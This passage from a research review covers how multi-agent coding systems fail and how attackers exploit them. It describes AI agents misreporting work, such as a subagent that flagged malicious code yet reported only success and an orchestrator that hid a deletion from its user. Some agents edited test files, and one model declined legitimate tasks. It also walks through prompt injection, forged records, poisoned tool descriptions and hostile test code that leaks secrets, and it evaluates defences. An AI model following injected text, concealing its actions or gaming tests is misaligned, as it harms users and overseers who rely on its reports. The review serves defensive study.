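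These messages were much better than the ones agents sent each other in the other two benchmarks. Software generated them from a finished change, so they were complete and correct, and the agent had them before it wrote anything. An agent working in parallel can usually describe only a plan or unfinished code, which may still change. The 89 recoveries are therefore evidence that agents can use accurate information, but not that messaging during parallel work would be as effective.

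### Why the results give no rate for everyday work

The three benchmarks provide strong evidence that parallel edits can fail even when each agent does its own part correctly. The researchers kept the requests fixed while changing how the agents worked, and the failures appeared across several models and harnesses. The results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary projects, because the researchers chose tasks whose changes interact. Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory task only if simple merging of the two reference solutions failed, and they call the benchmark "diagnostic rather than a prevalence estimate".

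The overall loss depends on how common contradictory tasks are. In ParallACT, Opus 4.8's success rate on these tasks fell by 46 percentage points when agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other. If one in a hundred pairs of parallel tasks were contradictory and the rest did not interact, the average loss would be about half a percentage point. If one in three pairs were contradictory, the loss would be about 15 points.

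Xia and colleagues looked for natural examples among Django's pull requests, which are proposed changes that others review before merging them into the main code. They found 417 pairs that edited at least one file in common, and had agents implement the two changes in each pair separately, starting from the same version of the code. In 834 runs, they found one integration failure.

Their first count had been much higher because of two grading errors. Some agents had edited test files, which could interfere with the hidden tests. The researchers had also run only a patch's own tests on that patch, but both sets of tests on the merged code. Suppose patch B breaks one of task A's tests all by itself. The first procedure never ran that test on B alone, so the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like an effect of combining the patches. The corrected procedure discards agents' edits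 to tests and runs the same tests every time. It counts

Δ = |*F*(merged) \ (*F*(A) ∪ *F*(B))|

where *F* is the set of tests that fail. Δ is thus the number of tests that pass with each patch alone but fail with both. Nearly all the apparent failures disappeared.

But the correction may exclude too many tests. A test of A's new feature will normally fail with patch B alone, because patch B doesn't contain the feature. The formula as printed would then exclude that test, even if the merge broke the feature. It would also exclude a test of the price example, because the first agent's patch doesn't contain the bulk update. The constructed Django tasks can't have been scored this way, since the failures counted there are of this kind. If the pull request pairs were scored this way, the figure of one case in 834 is too low.

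Two other features of the sample tend to lower the count. Reviewers had already accepted the original changes and may have made them compatible in the process. Xia and colleagues also discarded every pair whose original patches had a textual conflict, about 36% of the candidates in one representative batch, so the sample leaves out many of the pairs most likely to cause problems.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, avoided selecting for conflict by drawing tasks at random from two benchmarks in which agents build a whole program or library. A main agent in Codex decided how to divide the work and could start subagents that all worked in the same folder. Performance did not collapse as it did in ParallACT. Teams passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than single agents, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the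 single agent did at least as well. Dividing a program into modules could break it where the modules depended closely on each other. But an orchestrator that chooses its own split and can test and repair the result seems to avoid most of the damage, at least when it builds a program from scratch.

Field data on finished work would miss some of the most important cases. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* measures textual conflicts because researchers can detect them reproducibly without setting up each project's software. That method would classify the price example as a successful merge. Xia and colleagues argue that to estimate how often parallel agents break each other's code, researchers would need records of the agents' work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

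## What records of failed runs show

Experiments mostly find the failures they are designed to test for. Reading a run's trace, which records its messages, tool calls and results, can reveal others. Incident logs, bug reports and rejected pull requests add evidence about the software around the model and what happens to the code after a run.

### From a trace to a label

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed the most detailed of these classifications, called MAST. They worked in three stages:

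1. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without fixing any categories in advance. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.
2. Three annotators labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with 15 traces in all.
3. OpenAI's model o1 received the definitions with some labelled examples and labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems.

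The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*(observed) − *p*(chance)) / (1 − *p*(chance))

Here *p*(observed) is how often two annotators agree and *p*(chance) is how often they would agree by luck. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high, but that figure covers only the 15 traces of the second stage, not all 150, and they had just spent about ten hours settling the definitions together. They still reached 0.79 on two systems that weren't used to develop the categories.

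The model's agreement with people was 0.77. It missed 23% of the labels that people gave, and people disagreed with 17% of the labels it gave. Its 94% accuracy is less informative, because most of the 14 labels are absent from any given trace and a model could score well by usually answering "absent".

### Fourteen kinds of failure

| Group | Kinds of failure, with their share of all labels |
|---|---|
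| System design (44%) | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
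| Verification (24%) | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

A coding example of the first group comes from ChatDev, the simulated software company of 2023. A user asked it for a version of the word game Wordle that picks a new word each day without a fixed word bank, but the program ChatDev wrote used one.

The second group includes a failure that could easily happen in the login task. HyperAgent, a system in which a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code, had to fix a bug in pylint, a Python code checker. The search agent found the cause and wrote out a fix. Its report to the planner named the right file and function but left out the fix, so the planner kept investigating.

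Cemri and colleagues illustrate the third group with a chess program written by ChatDev. The program passed the review stages because its code compiled, but it was never checked against the rules of chess, and it failed when run.

The researchers tried two repairs on ChatDev, using 32 small programming tasks. Rewriting the role descriptions so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it raised the success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. Letting the work loop back until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied the reviews raised the rate to 40.6%. These gains are three and five extra programs, and the paper reports no repeated runs for them, so luck could explain much of the difference. The loop also allowed more model calls. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the larger gain was less than two percentage points.

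In attempts to repair a two-agent mathematics system, a clearer prompt did at least as well as a redesign with three specialists.

### Why these are not production rates

Cemri and colleagues report that the systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. The systems were open-source frameworks running benchmark tasks, so the figures don't directly measure how often commercial coding agents fail for their users. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, repeats the figures but calls the systems "the production frameworks". Meiklejohn also writes that human experts annotated every trace, but most of the traces have labels only from o1.

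The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open coding models, all released between 2023 and 2025, so the failure rates are out of date. Two hundred of the traces come from CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023 that repeated steps it had already finished in 196 of them.

About half the traces involve software development, but nearly all of those are attempts to write small programs such as Tic-Tac-Toe or Sudoku from scratch. Only 30 of the 1,642 traces come from fixing bugs in existing projects.

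The percentages in the table are shares of all the labels, not of the runs, so they add up to 100. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of labels, but 96 of 100 ChatDev runs with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder contained at least one.

### Which agent was responsible

MAST's labels don't identify which part of a system a developer should change to repair it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and had experts name the responsible component and the decisive step in each. Of these runs, 44 came from SWE-agent, the early coding agent, working on real bug reports. Because SWE-agent is a single agent, the researchers assigned responsibility to its parts, such as planning and tool use.

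Which agent is held responsible for a failed run depends partly on the rule for assigning blame. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, that agent is responsible. Suppose the search subagent in the login task misread the session check, and a reviewer assigned to check the diagnosis approved the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, but the search subagent would be responsible under a rule based on the first harmful mistake.

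Experts didn't always agree, even with a fixed rule. Their first-round agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The best automated method identified the right component in 67% of runs and the right step in 33%, even though it was given the correct answer to each task and could rerun the system from a suspected step.

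Complete traces make it easier to find where a run went wrong. A model given the full trace found the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it could see only what each agent had written, and not the system's setup or what each agent had received. Developers of orchestrated systems therefore have good reason to save every brief and tool result as well as the reports.

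Newer models are better at identifying which agent caused a failure than which step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several on an older collection of failed runs in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). On long runs, averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36%. On short runs, averaging nine steps, the figures were 67% and 51%. Some of the errors come from missing evidence, because the collection records only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from those. A specialised method, *BLADE* (2026), reached 67% for the agent and 58% for the step, averaged over five sets of failures, some of which researchers had caused on purpose.

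### Faults in the software around the agents

Some failures begin outside the agents. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents on a production platform that builds, tests and repairs software from written requirements. The platform's operators recorded each incident as they diagnosed it. In most cases they confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and watching the failure return, which is much stronger evidence about causes than a label on a trace.

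Many of the incidents involve methods borrowed from ordinary web services, such as the circuit breaker, software that stops sending requests after too many errors. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the work made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so a breaker that counted errors could not have stopped it. A person eventually ended the run.

The platform also had breakers that tracked progress instead of errors, and one of these caused a different failure. It compared the identifiers reported by each failed repair attempt and stopped the agent if they stayed the same. For one class of failures, the identifier was the name of the failed check, which didn't change whether the agent had fixed no defects or four. The breaker therefore stopped every such repair in the third round. In one run, all six components had been complete, but the run ended with three.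 One of the lost components had gone from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, and both remaining tests needed only a single missing entry.

Retries cause trouble when an action should happen only once. Reading a file twice does no harm, but publishing an event or charging a customer twice may. The usual protection is a unique key for each such action, which lets the receiving system ignore a repeat. Programmers can add keys to actions they know about in advance, but an agent chooses its actions while running, so some may not have keys.

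On this platform, a service's event log sat outside the workspace that the software cleaned between attempts. After six runs of the checks over four hours, the log held 21 events. A test that expected exactly one event found three, because events from earlier runs were still there. The service's code was correct, and no change to it could have made the test pass. Shaikh and colleagues propose a ledger that would detect repeated effects, but they haven't built it.

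In twelve incidents, the platform's rules also blocked agents from finishing their work. In the most expensive, a mistaken diagnosis determined which files a repair agent could read and change, and the file with the defect was left out. The agent used 107 turns without an accepted edit. In another, a test called a service without the required login information, and the service correctly refused. The system treated the refusal as a defect and sent the work back six times in about an hour.

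Attributing faults to the wrong components also caused damage. After a fault in two components, the platform reopened five for repair, and agents broke working code in the other three.

The incidents all come from one system, and its builders diagnosed them. The system enforces more rules than most, so it has more opportunities to block good work. Shaikh and colleagues warn against using the log to estimate how often failures happen, since routine ones often went unrecorded. They also report no controlled comparison of the system with and without their proposed remedies.

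### Bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Public bug reports cover more users but give less detail about causes. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 user-reported bugs on GitHub that were closed by 12 December 2025. Of these, 2,343 were in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI. The counts also depend on how many users each product has and how each project labels reports, so they don't show which product is most reliable.

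| Part of the system | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calling tools and outside services | 1,455 | 37.6% |
| Running and monitoring commands | 963 | 25.0% |
| User interface | 629 | 16.3% |
| Saved state and memory | 352 | 9.1% |
| Model reasoning and planning | 246 | 6.4% |
| Prompts and context | 219 | 5.6% |

Problems with configuration and outside services caused 37% of the bugs, while the model's behaviour caused 10%. The model may be responsible for more than a tenth of all failures, because Zhang and colleagues generally don't count a single wrong answer as a bug, and users are more likely to report a crash than a poor edit they can fix themselves. The researchers also inferred the location of each bug from the report and discussion, without reproducing it.

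The study doesn't separate bugs in delegation from other bugs. Its largest category, "Tool / API Orchestration", covers tool calls of every kind, including those of a single agent. Some smaller categories do relate to lost information. In 38 bugs, for example, the harness removed something important when it shortened the conversation.

### Rejected pull requests and faulty code

Rejected pull requests show what happened to an agent's work after it left the harness. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Project maintainers had merged 71% of them. The researchers sampled 600 of the rejected ones and could still open 562. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected requests, after excluding those reviewed only by bots. Both samples come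 from the same dataset, so they are not fully independent.

| Reason for rejection | Ehsani and colleagues (562) | Peralta and colleagues (353) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the agent's work or conduct | 146 (26%) | 126 (36%) |
| Duplicate, unwanted or otherwise unsuitable | 188 (33%) | 110 (31%) |
| No meaningful review, or no visible reason | 228 (41%) | 117 (33%) |

The categories match only roughly. In the first sample, 99 of the 146 faults were failed builds or tests, and 142 of the 188 unsuitable requests duplicated other work. An orchestrator that starts several agents on overlapping tasks could produce duplicates even if all their code worked. Neither study separates agents that delegated from agents that worked alone, so the counts can't show how often orchestrators caused the duplication.

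The share of requests that failed because of the agent depends heavily on how those with no visible reason are counted. Excluding them raises the share to 44% in the first sample and 53% in the second. In the sample of *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 68% had no clear feedback. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes another study that found mostly functional failures, but that study covered only rejected requests with review comments. Reviewers may be more likely to comment when they can point to a defect.

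Acceptance is also an imperfect measure. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged requests and found that people had requested changes or added their own in 15% of them.

The nine failure patterns that DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, published in January 2026 describe faults in finished code. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into these patterns:

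- layouts that don't match the request
- mistakes in tracking an application's current state
- wrong business rules
- database errors
- failed connections to outside services
- security holes
- repeated code
- poor awareness of the rest of the project
- errors hidden from the user

In one example, a shop was supposed to take 10% off any order over $40. The agent's code took 10% off each item over $40 instead. In another, a journal application contained a placeholder instead of an access key for an AI service, so its request for a summary failed. The application displayed a stock sentence as if it were the summary.

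DAPLab doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so we can't tell which is most common. The patterns complement MAST's labels because they describe faults in the product rather than in the process that produced it. A wrong discount, for example, could come from a misread request, a detail missing from a brief, or a reviewer that only checked whether the program ran. Hidden errors are a particular problem for an orchestrator, because a program that displays a stock sentence after a failure can pass a test that only checks whether some text appears on the screen.

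### Typed hand-offs and shared state

One proposed fix for lost information is a typed hand-off, a message with named fields that ordinary software checks before delivery. A brief might have to include the file to change, the relevant error and the tests to run. If a required field is empty, the harness returns the brief to the orchestrator. Cemri and colleagues list standard message formats as a possible remedy but leave them for future research.

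Typed hand-offs should work best for exact details, which software can check more easily than whether a diagnosis is right. A format that required the field name "file_data" would have caught the omissions that Srivastava and colleagues found, if the developer had known to require it.

HyperAgent's planner already wrote to the other agents in a fixed format, with one field for background and one for the request, but this did not ensure that the search agent's report on the pylint bug would include the fix it had found. A required field for proposed fixes might have helped. Cemri and colleagues doubt that formats alone are enough, because agents often misjudge what other agents need to know.

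A related repair is explicit shared state, a record of interfaces and decisions that all the agents can read. Shaikh and colleagues report one encouraging case. Two services had twice failed seven of eight acceptance tests because they had no declared database structure in common. After the platform declared the structure in advance, both services followed it on the first attempt. But the platform was also changing in other ways, and nobody ran the same tasks with and without the declaration. These studies therefore do not measure the effect of either repair on coding teams.

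### Symptoms, causes and missing comparisons

A developer who relies on a failure's label can end up changing the wrong part of the system. In one HyperAgent run, the editing agent reported that it had changed a function in Flask, a web framework, but the change had never reached the file. Cemri and colleagues use this run as their example of stopping too early. A developer who saw only that label might adjust the rule for ending a task, but checking the file after each edit would be more useful. Cemri and colleagues classify the pylint case as a mismatch between reasoning and action, although the practical problem was that a fix was left out of a report.

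For the same reason, the labels can't show how many extra failures splitting a task causes. Only three of the 14 kinds of failure require a second agent by definition: disobeying an assigned role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. They make up about 4% of the labels. The share of failures that involve coordination is probably higher, as the pylint case suggests, but a single agent can also repeat steps, drift off a task or skip a check.

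Failed runs alone don't show how dangerous a fault is, because the same fault may be just as common in successful runs. Cemri and colleagues labelled faults in both successful and failed runs of two systems. In MetaGPT, another simulated software company, they found disobedience of the task in 33% of successful runs and 17% of failed ones. These percentages fit a sample of 12 successes and 18 failures, which would mean four runs against three, too few to show that disobedience helps. But someone who read only the failed runs might well have blamed disobedience for three of the failures.

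To measure what orchestration adds, researchers would have to label successful and failed runs of both single agents and teams on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues' error counts for each topology came close to this, though it's uncertain how well they apply to code.

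## Attack tests: how false or hostile content passes between components

The failed runs described so far were accidents. An attacker can cause similar failures on purpose by putting text where an agent will read it, such as in a bug report, a file in an outside package or a tool description. In an orchestrated system, the text can also influence agents that never open the source, because a subagent restates it in its report.

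| Attack | What the attacker plants | How it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | An instruction in a file, issue or web page | The agent follows it as if the user had given it |
| False status report | A fake error message or progress note | The orchestrator changes its plan to deal with a problem that doesn't exist |
| Forged record | A false fact, with no instruction | The agent believes it and acts on it |
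| Poisoned tool description | Hostile text in a tool's description | The model reads it along with its list of tools, even if it never calls that tool |
| Hostile code | Code in a test file or build script | The agent runs it as an ordinary part of the task |

### From an outside package to a code change

Suppose the login code from the earlier example uses an outside package. An attacker has added a false note to the package's documentation, claiming that the package now checks for expired sessions, so projects no longer need their own check.

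1. The search subagent reads the note while looking for the cause of the failing test. It reports that the test fails because of an obsolete session check, which the project can drop.
2. The report reaches the orchestrator as the result of its own tool call. Nothing in it shows that the word "obsolete" comes from the package's documentation and not from the project's code.
3. The orchestrator tells the editing subagent to delete the check.
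4. The login test passes, and sessions no longer expire.

The orchestrator might have distrusted the note if it had read it, but it saw only the subagent's conclusion.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) gave an early demonstration of this path in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They describe it as laundering the attacker's request (a case of the confused deputy problem). They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family. In the main test, the user asked the system to read a web page, which led the agents to a file. In most versions, the file was written to look like an error message that could be fixed by running the attacker's code. Subagents passed the false error on, and the system ran the code in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models. (For AutoGen, the paper's results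 for individual models imply higher averages of about 67% to 77%.) Ordinary prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

The individual models were often more careful than the systems built from them. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user directly asked it to. In several CrewAI runs, the coding subagent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run.

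A second subagent may not help if it reads the same source as the first. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run with MiniMax-M3 as orchestrator, in which a web page contained an instruction to delete a file. The first subagent deleted the file and returned the content the user wanted. The subagent assigned to verify this work also read the page and ran the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and didn't mention the deletion in its answer to the user.

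*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks sent through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and that input filters miss these attacks because they never inspect those messages.

### What newer models resist

Newer models are much better at resisting explicit instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to take a harmful action and hide it from the user. They succeeded in 2.5% of attempts in the coding scenarios. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can keep trying, though, and participants succeeded against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

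More recent models do better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside company's injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized the card, quotes a success rate of 0.41% for attacks that adapt to Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Rates in one setting are a poor guide to rates in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test, but in a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

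Models are much more likely to follow an injected request when it looks harmless and appears in a bug report. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, added a line to real bug reports asking the agent to write a code to a new file or delete an existing one. An undefended agent running GPT-5.2 complied 97% of the time. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, reported a 98.9% success rate with a request to create an unrelated file. The agent's job was to act on the bug report, so it probably treated the extra request as part of the task.

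Attacks on coding agents seem to be rare on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the project maintainers' own agents. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed attacks in visible text, such as the false note in the package.

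They then replayed the 43 attacks against five current models, with fake tools that recorded each call without running it. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight of them. The other four models followed none, but Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 cases, which stopped the legitimate task as well as the attack. When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments, Luna followed none of the attacks.

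### A strong orchestrator with a weaker reader

In the workshop paper *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how cheaper, weaker subagents affect a strong orchestrator when the hostile content is a false fact instead of an instruction.

One test used 180 fictional facts, such as who designed a treaty. The genuine record of each fact sat in a folder with other files and at least one forgery, and the agent had to choose between two names. Nearly all the forgeries gave two clues that they were fake, because they were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct and lacked the accession line that every genuine record had. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if the system had answered correctly without the forgery.

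In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the weaker subagents ran Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The forgeries were a notice correcting the record, a senior archivist's note saying that others had misread it, several later sources repeating the false claim, and all three combined. The table shows failures out of 180; a dash marks a condition Wang and Mannby did not run.

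| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker subagent | Orchestrator with equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combination | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, correction without clues | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
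| Codex, repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Codex, combination | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without clues | 180 | – | 180 | – |

With the combined forgery in Claude Code, Opus 5 failed once when it read the files itself and 75 times when it had to rely on Haiku. It never failed with an equally strong subagent. Delegating also caused no errors when the folder contained no forgeries, so the weaker reader probably caused the failures. Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in their own simple harness. Five pairs with a weaker subagent failed 92 to 148 times out of 180, and three pairs of equal models failed one to six times.

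The paper's claim that orchestrators almost never fail when working alone is true only of selected forgeries. Across all the forgeries in the table, Opus 5 working alone failed in 208 of 720 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 451 of 900. Where the orchestrator already fails alone, delegation can add few failures. Accepting the forged corrections that contain no clues also may not be a failure, because they look just like genuine corrections, and an agent that rejected them would have to reject genuine ones too.

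The title is also a little too strong. With the combined forgery, Claude Code failed 42% of the time, far more often than Opus 5 alone (1%) but much less often than Haiku alone (76%). The system also didn't reproduce Haiku's particular mistakes, since it failed on 57 of the 136 facts that Haiku got wrong when run alone, the number expected by chance.

When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing accession line or the date problem in all 180 trials. The Haiku subagents' reports included such a warning in only 96 of 180. The orchestrator failed in 54 of the 84 trials without a warning and despite a warning in 21 of the other 96, so lost warnings may explain much of the harm but not all of it. With the archivist's note, losing the warning made no clear difference.

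In another test, models accepted a false report more often when it came as a subagent's result (102 of 120 trials) than when the same report came as a message from another agent (18 of 39).

These experiments probably overstate the risk in everyday coding. Wang and Mannby forced the orchestrator to delegate, by removing its file tools in Claude Code and by instructing it to delegate in Codex. In normal use, the orchestrator could open a suspicious file itself. They also say that each product runs subagents on a weaker model by default, but a Claude Code subagent normally runs on the orchestrator's model.

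The facts were fictional, so the models had no other knowledge to compare them with. Explicit instructions failed wherever the researchers tried them. The attack also failed to transfer to a code repository, where an agent can check most claims with one search. It worked in a simulated issue tracker, where the system failed in 8 of 20 trials with delegation and in none of 19 without. So the greater danger for a coding team may be false claims that agents can't check in the code, such as what a customer asked for or why the developers chose an old design.

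### Poisoned tools and hostile repositories

A poisoned tool description can reach the orchestrator without passing through a subagent. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attacks through MCP servers, the outside programs that offer tools to agents. Most used tool descriptions, and others used tool results and similar channels. The tests combined 18 models with 11 frameworks for building agents, plus OpenAI's interface without a framework.

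The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, but that figure includes cases in which the agent only called the attacker's tool. The researchers confirmed that a planted secret had reached the attacker's server in 12% of the successes, or about 3% of all tests.

The choice of model affected the attack success rate far more than the choice of framework. The rate ranged from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as a prompt injection but still carried it out. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence. A scanner for suspicious descriptions, similar in purpose to the one in Hermes, rejected only 20 of the 45 attacks and also rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. The study didn't test finished coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex, which may have their own defences.

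*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit in MCPTox, an earlier benchmark. The competition results don't support that as a general rule. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and vulnerability, and within the Claude family the more capable models resisted attacks better.

Hostile code doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, took 20 real repositories and planted code that sent a secret to an outside server. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on four kinds of task, about 480 times each:

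| Task | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

An agent asked to run tests often does so without reading them first. In smaller trials with OpenCode and Claude Code, running tests also led to the highest number of successful attacks and the fewest warnings. Security rules in the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. These attacks are a problem for an orchestrator because running the tests is also its best check on what subagents report. Limits on network access could keep the secret from leaving even when the code runs.

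Hostile text can also spread through the project's own files. *CARI* (2026) describes an attack in which a coding agent copied a malicious instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran the file, followed the instruction and wrote it into another file for the next agent. This worked five times in a row, although the agents shared no conversation. A fresh context therefore gives no protection against hostile text that an earlier agent saved on disk, though a single chain isn't enough to tell how often such attacks would spread.

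### Separating reading from acting

The most direct structural defence is to have a quarantined agent with no dangerous tools read untrusted text, so that the privileged agent that has those tools never sees it. Read-only search subagents, such as those in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), provide only part of this separation, because they can still repeat hostile text in their reports.

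How much full separation impairs the agent's work depends on how much information the reader may pass on. Hu and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the reader passes on nothing, on 232 bug reports. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs because it never learned what was wrong.

*L3M* (2026) limits the reader's reply to one of three words, and ordinary software rejects anything else. The reader might, for example, answer whether a report describes a fault in a particular component. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, which may be enough to sort a bug report but not to fix the bug.

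Jacob and colleagues are less strict and allow numbers, true-or-false values and choices from fixed lists. Their reader can name the type of bug and point to files and line numbers, but can't write a sentence. Every attack failed, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, or from about 123 to 81 of 180. They attribute the drop to the role of ordinary language in explaining a bug.

Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues propose, lets the reader send hints of up to 100 characters. The reader can see what the acting agent has done so far, so a hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step. The design preserved performance but roughly doubled the cost. CaMeL, the last row in the table below, instead prevents the model that plans the work from seeing untrusted text.

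| What the acting or planning model receives | Tasks completed without and with the defence | Successful attacks without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% → 0% | 97.0% → 0% |
| Numbers and fixed choices | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |
| A plan made in advance, with untrusted values kept hidden (CaMeL) | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% |

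The first three rows come from bug fixing with GPT-5.2. The CaMeL figures come from office, travel and banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

Twin Agent's 100-character limit on hints does not guarantee that attacks will fail. The system relies on the assumption that strong models are hard to manipulate with short messages, and on a detector that screens each hint. Hu and colleagues designed an attack against it that succeeded in 11 of 232 attempts (4.7%). They reran those 11 cases five times each and none succeeded again, so luck played a large part.

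Neither Twin Agent nor the fixed choices protect against false information. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make their reader point to the wrong code. A false claim that a session check is obsolete fits into 100 characters. In both studies, the attackers asked for actions unrelated to the bug, so the zeros in the table don't cover an attacker who proposes a plausible but harmful fix.

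### Tracking where text came from

Another approach is to label each piece of data with its origin and check the labels before the agent acts. CaMeL does this and also separates planning from reading untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model writes a short program using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks its rules before every tool call. An attacker may be able to change a value, such as an address, but can't add a step to the program.

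Like other fixed routes, planning first suits debugging poorly. It also halved the number of tasks completed in the comparison above, although Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL fewer retries than its default. They report 30.9% and note that the original paper reported about 35%.

Labels are harder to use when a model has rewritten the text. If a subagent reads one hostile file and nineteen safe ones, its three-sentence report could contain something from any of them, so a cautious system must label the whole report untrusted. The orchestrator's next brief then becomes untrusted too. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this over-tainting. A system with strict rules may block ordinary work or constantly ask a person for permission. *SafeFlow* (2026) traces possible paths from untrusted sources to risky actions through the messages between agents, but some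 of the information it uses comes from a model, which can make mistakes.

A much simpler check would help on GitHub, where software that acts on hidden messages meant for AI agents should at least verify who wrote them. Two thirds of the hidden, AI-directed texts that Nakibly and Babo found were messages that projects used to coordinate their own agents. Anyone who can comment can post an imitation, and 47 of these messages recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real format, and they didn't test whether the receiving software verifies the author.

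### Checking the original record

An orchestrator can also check the source before it relies on a report. Wang and Mannby tested this in a small experiment in which delegation had led to 15 failures in 40 trials. When the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself, it had no failures. A verifier that required the subagent to quote the original reduced failures to three, and one told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to one. The last two results are too close to tell which method is better, and a verifier warned about unreliable files might also reject genuine corrections.

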